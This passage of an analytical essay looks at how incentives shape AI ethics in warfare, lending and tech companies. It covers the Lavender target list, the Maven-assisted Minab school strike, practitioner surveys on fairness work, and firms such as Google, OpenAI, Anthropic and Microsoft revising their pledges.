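Proper reviews would have taken a lot of time. Ten officers working ten hours a day could finish 37,000 reviews in about two days at 20 seconds each, but would need about two months at ten minutes each. According to +972 Magazine, a 2021 book published under a pen name by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, described humans as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Omohundro used the same reasoning to predict that competition would remove human approval early.

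If the 10% figure is right, the Israeli army's list had an error rate not far from Patriot's, but Patriot's victims were on the military's own side and the list's were on the other side. US forces found it intolerable that 18% of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft, and stopped Patriot units from firing on their own authority. The Israeli army reportedly gave its officers sweeping approval to use the list, even though one name in ten would have been wrong.

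Much of this remains unverified. The 37,000 are people the system marked, and the army did not necessarily attack all of them. The error rate depends on whom the army counted as a fighter and how it checked, and outsiders cannot inspect the records. It is also unclear how often intelligence officers made mistakes without Lavender, which is the comparison the army would want. The six sources may have worked in units with unusually poor practices. Their testimony is good evidence that some reviews were very brief, but not enough to estimate how many people a longer review would have saved. The military's assurance that humans made the decisions is just as hard to check.

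### Maven and the school in Minab

The best-documented case of American AI-supported targeting comes from the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. By then the Pentagon had made the Maven Smart System central to its operations. The data analytics company Palantir supplies Maven, which grew out of a project that Google left after its staff protested. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Officials say that with Maven, work that used to take hours now takes minutes.

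Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

With this system, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Within a month the number had reached 13,000, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children.

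A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but by late November the Pentagon had still not released the results of its investigation. The government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a neighbouring base, according to Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties. But a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

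Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and satellite images showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Government auditors criticised it in 2020, and its replacement is years late.

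The reports allow a rough division between what the software did and what people did:

| Stage | What reportedly happened | Software or people |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The database still listed the school as a military site | People, with outdated software |
| Target list | The site went into Maven with the wrong label and emerged among the recommended first-day targets | Software, using people's data |
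| Error checking | Some staff relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence | People |
| Review | No specialist in preventing civilian harm examined the site | People |
| Timing | The administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to check targets | People |
| Approval | Commanders kept the final decision on what to strike | People |

The missiles seem to have worked. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate, guided weapons, not stray ones, had hit the school. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A later Bloomberg investigation, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, gave more weight to over-reliance on AI. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* recounts that some military staff had expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence.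 Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Palantir and the officials may both be right. Software can do everything its contract requires and still make a mistake more likely if its users believe it performs a check that it does not. Some staff at Central Command seem to have trusted a safeguard that did not exist, which is a form of automation bias. The available reports do not establish that AI independently chose to attack a school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out.

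Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, the people most likely to notice, by about 90%, NDTV reports, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. If each review took an hour, ten specialists working ten hours a day could check 1,000 targets in ten days, but one would need 100 days. Their review was optional, so the strike could go ahead without it.

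The deadline was also a choice. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice.

### Care against speed

Armed forces have good reasons of their own to avoid harming civilians. A missile that hits a school instead of a naval base is wasted. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An officer who ignores this rule may face prosecution. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that his command was working to reduce civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject.

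Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, however, told O'Connor that forces were using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still fighting. The number of targets struck was therefore a poor guide even to the military's own success, though commanders can easily count it and report it every day.

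Feldstein's account fits Minab better. Cutting the specialists, making their review optional and rushing the target list all saved money or time by weakening a check on who was at the site. The response to Minab also looks weaker than the response to the Patriot mistakes in 2003. The Air Force restricted Patriot after two mistakes, whereas US forces went from 1,000 targets in Iran to 13,000 within a month of the Minab strike. The comparison is a little unfair, because restricting Patriot hurt the war effort much less than slowing an entire air campaign would have.

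Armed forces have a real but unreliable interest in accuracy, because they put off dull and expensive maintenance even when their own people are at risk. Indifference to outsiders therefore does not explain every failure. An up-to-date target database would help an army win as well as spare civilians, yet the United States had neglected its own for decades. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used old maps. The agency's director told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin, according to The New York Times. Patriot's faulty system for recognising friendly aircraft is a similar case.

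Accuracy at one task also does not ensure accuracy at another. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. Commanders have a strong military reason to improve that figure. But better image recognition would not have corrected the label on the school unless someone had also set the software to compare the label with the image.

Palantir made a change of that kind only after the strike. It has reportedly modified its software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The company could evidently build such a feature once it had a reason to. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent it, "so they don't get them". This is what one would expect from the earlier example of two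 contractors bidding for targeting software, at least until a disaster threatens the supplier's reputation.

Nobody outside the military can say how typical Minab was. One mistaken strike among 13,000 targets would be a very low error rate, but outsiders learn only of the errors that someone documents. The New York Times reported damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran. According to Airwars, Cooper denied that American munitions were involved in the 38 cases other than Minab. He may be right, but the public cannot see the assessment he relied on.

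Secrecy hides successes as well. If an officer cancels a strike because Maven has shown children near the target, the army has little reason to announce it, and doing so might reveal how it gathers intelligence. A force that takes great care and one that takes little can therefore look much the same from outside. Lewis warned that even the force itself cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it does not assess the effects of the operations they support.

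The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that a House bill would require the Pentagon to give Congress one such assessment, its report on the Minab school strike, within 30 days of completing it. Officials familiar with the investigation said in October that it had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon maintained that it was still under way.

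## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Outsiders can rarely examine a lender's model and almost never a target list, but they can talk to the people who work on them. Employees can explain why a company tested a model, who objected and who made the final decision. Their answers are much weaker evidence of what the company then deployed. Two lenders could both truthfully say that they search for fairer models, even if one trains thousands of candidates and the other deletes a single input and tries again. Staff at Earnest could have cited its rule on certificates for new lending criteria, even though the company never followed that rule.

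### What 161 studies found

Companies usually call this kind of work "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy, safety and explaining how a model reaches its results. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three observed and questioned people at their workplace, and only two ran controlled experiments.

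Interviewers usually have to promise anonymity. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies, and assured nervous contacts that the findings would not identify any person, team or company. These promises encourage people to be frank but stop anyone from checking an answer against the model it describes.

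Deng and colleagues count 130 studies with participants from the United States and only nine with participants from Asia, but elsewhere they put the US share at 38% and don't explain the difference. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes one of the fairness toolkits the studies discuss. All nine have written studies of the kind they reviewed. Their conclusions are nevertheless unflattering to technology companies.

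Practitioners do report progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some discovered biases only by chance. From 2023 onwards, more participants described regular fairness tests, specialist jobs and written records of how their companies built and tested models. In some companies, good records counted towards an employee's performance targets, and staff kept them up although the work was laborious, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict.

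Most of the evidence for this trend compares different people at different times, so some of the change may reflect who agreed to take part. Vaast (2025), one of the studies in the review, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Their accounts are better evidence that attitudes changed, though products may have changed less.

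More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than building and releasing systems. Staff described small teams that had to fit their tests into timetables and budgets set by the people building the models or product features. In studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025), participants said that lack of time had made their bias checks superficial. Managers often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups had even less time for it than large companies. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, 2025) found that fairness often ranked below other priorities in interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries, so the problem is not limited to American firms.

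The three-quarters figure is a share of studies, not companies. Researchers tend to ask about obstacles, and people with a grievance may be more eager to talk. But the same complaint recurs over six years and across many kinds of job, so it is hard to dismiss.

A similar number of studies found that staff lacked the knowledge to do the work well. Some staff applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding any of them, then picked some and used them to claim that the model was fair. A company could fix much of this by paying for training, so a lasting shortage of skill partly reflects its priorities.

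### How staff argue for ethical work

According to Deng and colleagues, staff have four main ways to win support from managers. They can make the work easier, appeal to long-term profit and reputation, show that customers want it, or point to current and future regulation.

All four affect how R + qF compares with C. Better tools lower C, because a fairness check that fits into a model's normal testing takes less staff time. Reputation and customer demand raise R. Regulation raises qF, and companies that expect a new law often hire staff and write procedures before it takes effect.

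Customer demand is a promising argument for some ethical values but not for others. In both examples that Deng and colleagues give, managers supported work on explaining a model's output once staff could show that customers wanted it. A bank that buys a credit model has reason to want explanations, because it must tell rejected applicants why it turned them down. But the bank is the customer, so applicants benefit from customer demand only when the bank wants what they need.

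Practitioners in many studies also said that justifying ethical practices by their profitability tended to produce superficial compliance. Hadley and colleagues (2024) described companies that adopted ethical practices only where they suited the business. A manager who agrees to fairness tests to protect the company's reputation has little reason to fix a problem the tests find if customers can't see it.

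Staff may choose these arguments because managers listen to them, even if staff have different reasons of their own. In *The Fair Lending Model*, the interview study of US lenders, one lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

### Who can overrule a fairness team

*The Fair Lending Model* is the most useful of these studies for judging banks because it draws on engineers and lawyers at lenders, as well as regulators and outside specialists. It shares two authors with the 161-study review, so the two papers are not fully independent.

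Deng and colleagues write that companies in regulated industries, including finance, often make fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely support it properly. The three studies they cite are about healthcare and human resources. Lenders seem to be better organised, as everyone the researchers interviewed at a firm covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance.

Lenders typically rank their models by risk. For the riskiest, such as those that approve loans or set interest rates, the fair lending team reviews the inputs, measures the gaps between groups and, if a gap is large enough, looks for a fairer model. The team then has to persuade the managers who run the lending business to use it. One engineer said that an executive may decide the fairer model is not worth its cost and "bet the entire legal risk" on the original. This is very close to comparing R +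 qF with C, and the person making the comparison is usually responsible for earning money from the model.

Much of the argument is about how much accuracy the lender can give up, and many participants said their firms would accept almost no loss. Some lenders measure accuracy with the KS statistic, which compares the share of defaulters a model would reject with the share of reliable borrowers it would reject. The KS is the largest gap between the two shares at any possible cut-off. If the gap is largest when the model rejects 70% of defaulters and 20% of reliable borrowers, the KS is 0.50. One participant described modellers who would refuse to consider an alternative at 0.49. If 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would default, the drop from 0.50 to 0.49 could mean one extra bad loan.

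The same participant, like Relman Colfax, compared such small losses with the 2.5% or 5% drop in performance that a lender may allow before retraining a model. The comparison suggests that some lenders can accept losses of this size when avoiding them would be inconvenient. It is imperfect, though, because retraining costs money and the fairer model will also get worse over time.

Lenders' own legal precautions also make fairer models harder to build. To avoid disparate treatment, many keep data on race and sex away from the people who build the models. One engineer said that when a test went badly, the builders were told only to change the model, and they did not know what to change because they could not see the results. Another lender gives its builders a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can use it in case they work out applicants' race from the results. An engineer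 who wanted to consider fairness while building models left one company partly because its compliance staff resisted.

Most participants said their firms looked for fairer models mainly by removing one input at a time and retraining. The tests by Blattner and colleagues suggest that this method works poorly, but it does produce a record to show an examiner. One engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of searching, which was very different from wanting to find a better model. A few firms searched much harder, training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the original. At another lender, the fair lending team often saw no point in testing conventional models because it was confident it could justify them.

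Participants worried more about regulators' examinations than about lawsuits, but some used other firms' settlements to argue for higher standards at their own. A penalty like Earnest's may therefore influence lenders more than its expected cost would suggest. But lenders can also treat a regulator's limited demands as a reason to do no more. One engineer said firms tested mainly for race and sex and showed little interest in other protected traits because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

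A lawyer at a lender said that the firm would not review its models at all without the legal risk. One outside specialist said that nobody does this work "out of the good and kindness of their heart". That is too strong, given the engineer who left because of it, and some outside specialists have a commercial reason to stress the legal risk, since they sell services to lenders that fear their regulators. Lenders gave these accounts when they still expected examiners to ask about disparate impact, before federal agencies retreated from enforcement.

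### What British financial firms report

Interviews are a poor guide to how common a practice is. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, try to measure this with a survey every two years. The fourth edition, published in October 2026, found that 86% of 196 firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between editions, and that most of the detailed results come from only 105 firms. The survey was also voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so firms with weak controls may have chosen not to take part.

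Firms reported being cautious about automated decisions. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of firms used AI agents, software that can carry out a series of tasks by itself, but mostly to make recommendations, with people making the decisions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents for high-impact decisions, such as approving outcomes for customers or starting payments.

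This caution may protect customers, but it also protects the bank, which would face losses and complaints if an agent made a mistake. The figures also cover only agents, so they exclude conventional credit models, which can reject applicants automatically.

In the 2024 edition, which has the latest available figures on how well firms understand their AI, 46% said they had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete one, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. These ratings are hard to interpret, since the most careful firms may be the most willing to admit gaps. Buying AI from outside suppliers probably makes it harder to understand. Such suppliers provided about a third of AI uses in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). By 2026 they provided 39% of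 systems, and 53% of those that firms rated as most important.

The ten largest users also had 62% of these important systems, so a percentage in which every firm has equal weight is of little use for understanding the systems that affect most customers.

The survey also covers what holds firms back, which the Bank of England discussed with banks and insurers at three meetings in late 2025. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants generally supported its rules, including its guidance on model risk management, and that most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Participants said that their firms' cautious risk teams could delay new systems, but disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. They attributed the caution partly to a shortage of AI skills and partly to the wish to prove compliance. Their support for the rules is not surprising, since they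 were talking to their regulator while officials from the FCA and the Treasury observed.

In a PwC survey of more than 1,000 American executives, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026), 90% said that financial companies needed to become more comfortable moving quickly. Yet 77% said that most of their AI investments had not produced measurable returns. PwC has an interest in selling advice on AI, but if the answers are sincere, many firms are hurrying to adopt AI before seeing measurable returns from it. In that case, a fairness team that asks for more time has to overcome executives' fear of falling behind as well as their concern for profit.

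The FCA's observations offer a partial check on what firms say about themselves. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes what the regulator saw when firms tested their AI that year. One firm had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, while others had added oversight only afterwards. The FCA gave examples of poor practice, such as excluding vulnerable customers by default and launching automated services without enough testing. It thought many firms were spending too little on governance, but it did not publish how many firms fell into each group.

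### Engineers and military work

Engineers can make a defence contract more expensive by refusing to work on it, and employee protests have occasionally led a company to give one up. The pressure engineers can apply depends on how many colleagues agree with them.

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies about Pentagon-funded projects. The title of Aiken, Kagan and Page's report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), quotes two of the answers. According to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), 38% felt positive about such work, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The biggest attraction was the chance to do advanced research on difficult problems.

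CSET reports that only 7% felt extremely negative, which is about 11 people. If this is typical, a company that needs 50 engineers for a military project can expect three or four to be strongly opposed, and can probably give them other work. Their opposition would then put little pressure on the company to restrict what the military does with its product.

The pressure may be greater for some projects than for others. Humanitarian projects were the most popular in the 2020 survey. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares two surveys, reports that most technology workers were willing to work for the Pentagon, but that their views varied with how it would use the product. An engineer willing to help with disaster relief might refuse to work on targeting software. The 2020 survey predates the recent use of language models in war, so opinions may have changed in either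 direction.

The research organisation RAND later surveyed employees in Silicon Valley, employees of defence contractors and graduates of selected universities. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reports that their attitudes to military AI were more similar than many people assumed. Their backgrounds differed more. According to Executive Gov, almost 20% of the contractors' software engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% of the Silicon Valley respondents. Engineers who have served may care more about whether a weapon is safe for the soldiers who use it, and may know more about the laws of war, but the reported results do not show whether they would do more to protect civilians.

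More recent interviews suggest that ethical concerns rarely stop commercial AI companies from selling to the Pentagon. Several people at such companies, interviewed for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), said their firms typically had no concerns about supplying it. The study concluded that AI companies consider ethics, but that this was unlikely to limit the military's access to their technology very much. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an exception.

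These interviewees mentioned several good practices: reducing unintended bias, making models reliable, allowing audits and being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. A military buyer would want most of these out of self-interest, whether or not they protected civilians.

*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) is a case study of Athena AI, an Australian defence company. It applies a method that grew out of a workshop with more than 100 people from 45 organisations. The method covers who is responsible for a system, how people control it, whether they can trust it, whether its use is lawful and how it records its actions. It is meant to make developers identify ethical risks during design and testing. A case study like this can show that a company followed such a process, but not whether it ever lost a sale or missed a delivery date as a result.

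A search found no interview study inside a defence contractor and no 2025 or 2026 survey of engineers about military work. Such studies may exist, but secrecy probably discourages both researchers and volunteers. Hawley's account of Patriot is one substitute, though he worked for the Army rather than the manufacturer. Lenders' employees have described how executives overrule a fairness team, but there is no comparable account of what happens when a contractor's testers ask for another month to check how often a weapon would mistake civilians for fighters.

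## What companies say compared with what they do

Defence contractors' staff rarely talk to researchers, but contractors, banks and AI companies all publish principles, sign contracts and report to investors. A principle is good evidence of a company's priorities only if the company has kept it when doing so was expensive. Since 2018 several AI companies that supply the Pentagon have had to decide whether to keep pledges that would cost them money, and they have abandoned some of the best-known ones.

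### Ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means using ethical language to improve a company's reputation without letting it limit what the company does. The name comes from greenwashing, which means exaggerating how well a company treats the environment. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits behind it. Having a policy is not enough either. Earnest had one, but its compliance officer never received the certificates.

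Ethics-washing is also hard to tell apart from a change of mind, because outsiders see the same broken promise in both cases. Managers may believe in a pledge when they publish it and abandon it years later, after they find out what it costs.

### OpenAI's vocabulary

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes about ethics. The researchers collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and 180 research publications that it wrote alone or with others. They used software to count words linked to 75 concepts and to group phrases by theme, then read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

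Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) and 31 of the publications (17.2%). Other words became much more common on the website:

| Mentions in web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |

The article that used the word "ethics" most often was about a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included it. OpenAI labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. Two of the three publications that mentioned ethics most had co-authors from outside the company.

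Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has engaged in significant ethics-washing. Their word counts are good evidence that OpenAI prefers to talk about safety and risk, but they are not enough to support that conclusion. The yearly totals are not adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so some of the growth may reflect more text. The main meaning of a word can also change between years. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule by which software trained through trial and error chooses its actions. OpenAI only later came to use it mainly for rules about AI.

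The near absence of the word "ethics" is also odd evidence of ethics-washing, since a company that wanted to look ethical would probably use it often. Wilfley and colleagues argue that companies prefer words such as "safety" because they sound procedural and avoid awkward questions about justice. That may be true, but "safety" can also describe real work, such as testing a model before release. Wilfley and colleagues did not compare OpenAI's words with its practices, and they recommend that other researchers do so.

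Text analysis can show what a company emphasises, to whom and when. It is more useful for judging conduct when it compares two versions of the same policy, because deleting a promise may allow the company to do something it had ruled out.

### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract to work on Project Maven, which at the time used AI to identify objects in drone video. Journalists revealed the contract the following March. About 4,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google should not be "in the business of war", and a dozen resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). On 1 June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

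Google executives had described the contract as worth only $9m, but The Intercept (2018) reported that they expected the work to grow to $250m a year. BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that $250m was the expected value of the whole deal. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $137bn that year, so even $250m a year would have been less than 0.2% of the total. Google could easily afford to refuse the work, as economic theory would predict for a supplier with large civilian markets.

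Suppose Google would have kept 20% of the $250m a year as profit, or $50m, and that each engineer who leaves costs $500,000 to replace. The dozen resignations then cost $6m. If 100 people had left, only 2.5% of those who signed the letter, replacing them would have cost $50m, a full year's profit. The threat of more resignations from the signers probably mattered more than the dozen that had already happened.

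Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the backlash over Maven, a military AI contract, had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). In public, Greene wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that the project's overall aim had been to save lives. Google would finish the work it had agreed to do but would not seek more contracts for Maven.

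Google published its AI principles the same day. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technology mainly intended to injure people or directly help injure them, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The word "directly" left some room for argument, because Google could have claimed that software for finding objects in video helps injure people only indirectly.

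In February 2025 Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). It announced the new principles in a post, *Responsible AI*, that did not mention the removal. *Responsible AI* described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together to support national security. Google kept a general commitment to international law and human rights, and said it would weigh the benefits of its work against the risks. A year later, Google (2026) said the change reflected its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

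In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the contract says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

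About 1,000 employees signed a letter against the deal, a quarter as many as in 2018, even though Alphabet's workforce has roughly doubled since then. If 2.5% of the signatories left, as in the earlier example, Google would lose 25 people and $12.5m. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had made it harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, said that many colleagues did not know about the contract.

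### OpenAI's military ban

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then removed the second phrase in an unannounced rewrite, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed. The new policy still told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example of such harm.

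OpenAI first explained that it wanted clear, easy-to-remember principles. It later said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect open-source software. According to Verdict, a spokesperson said it had been unclear whether the old ban allowed such work.

That is a reasonable argument for a cybersecurity exception, but OpenAI removed the whole ban. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of AI and warfare, told The Intercept that the new wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as its software was not directly involved in developing weapons. For example, a company can supply the maps, intelligence summaries and communications that a drone operator needs without developing a weapon.

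OpenAI's old ban on military use may never have lost OpenAI much business. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. A ban is only a stated priority until the company enforces it against a paying customer, so its removal is clearer evidence that OpenAI wanted military customers than that it gave up a value it had been acting on.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

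In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for preventing AI catastrophes. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This pledge concerned the danger of AI itself rather than military customers, and Anthropic removed it in February 2026.

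Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told Time magazine that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

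In the example suggested by Askell and colleagues' work, being careful is in a company's interest only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful too. Kaplan seems to think the chance is lower.

Anthropic (2026) gave two other reasons. Tests had not clearly shown whether its models had reached the dangerous levels defined in the policy, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. The company said it could have kept the old policy by defining the next level of safeguards so that it was easy to achieve, but this would have defeated the purpose.

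Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic explained its change openly, and it deserves some credit for that. But it also acknowledged that its existing safeguards had not been unreasonably burdensome, and that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead. So it kept the promise while the burden was manageable and withdrew it before the burden could become severe. While the promise was in place, it led to work on safeguards, including software that blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

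The new policy contains weaker promises but requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review it. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, so the policy is mainly evidence of what the company intends to do now.

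### How far competition explains the reversals

Competition explains some of these decisions better than others. It fits Anthropic's reasoning most closely, because a pause would directly help rivals. OpenAI did not mention rivals when it dropped its ban. It had a simpler commercial reason, since the ban might exclude customers it wanted. Google did refer to competition, but mostly between countries. Its weapons pledge also lasted more than six years while Microsoft and Amazon were selling cloud services to the military, so the existence of less restrictive rivals cannot explain why it dropped the pledge in 2025. The weaker position of staff and a more demanding government probably mattered as well.

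If competition is the real obstacle, a company should be willing to accept a limit that also applies to its rivals. Anthropic partly passes this test. It has promised to follow stricter safety standards if it is confident that other leading developers are doing the same, and says it has campaigned for laws to make AI companies more transparent. In its 2025 post, Google proposed no shared limit on AI weapons to replace the one it removed.

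A company with strong rivals can still enforce restrictions on its customers, as Microsoft did in 2025. In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The next month Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services because the company's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

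Microsoft gave up revenue and risked its relationship with a government by doing this, but it acted only after journalists had published the details. It had announced in May that a review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, and it had dismissed several employees who protested. It also continued to supply other parts of the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon. If it did, the decision may have protected Microsoft's reputation more than it protected Palestinians.

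By May 2026 Microsoft had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose, according to Nolan. The company had enforced its own terms against one foreign intelligence unit but accepted much looser ones from the US military, a far more important customer. Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted similar terms. Anthropic was the only main supplier to refuse, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

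### What banks and contractors publish

Banks and traditional defence contractors have made fewer dramatic promises. In his April 2023 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote that the bank employed more than 900 data scientists and 600 machine learning engineers. He also mentioned a team, including ethicists, that assessed the risks of AI, but did not give its size.

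The missing number does not show that the team was small, since a bank may not count its fair lending staff as AI staff. But the law already gives lenders a reason to employ such people, so even a large team would not show that JPMorgan cares about applicants more than the law requires. The number of models the bank had changed or rejected because they were unfair, and what this had cost, would be more informative. US bank examiners' findings are confidential, so a bank with an excellent record cannot easily cite them as proof.

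Comments to regulators could also reveal a bank's priorities. A bank that already tests its models thoroughly would lose little if a rule forced every competitor to do the same, and might gain. The banks and insurers that told the Bank of England they saw no need yet for detailed AI rules may have been satisfied with the existing rules, or they may have wanted to remain free to do less.

Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, two of the largest American weapons makers, say that they follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. A contractor loses no sales by adopting its customer's principles, so the statement is weak evidence of the contractor's own values. Adopting the principles may still improve the product if the Pentagon checks that the contractor has followed them.

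Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, a newer weapons company, argues that smart weapons can be more ethical than simple ones because a landmine cannot tell a school bus from a tank. He is right about landmines, but Anduril profits from selling smart weapons, and his claim depends on how often they make that distinction correctly in a real war. Published error rates would support the claim much better than the argument alone, though they might also help an enemy deceive the weapons.

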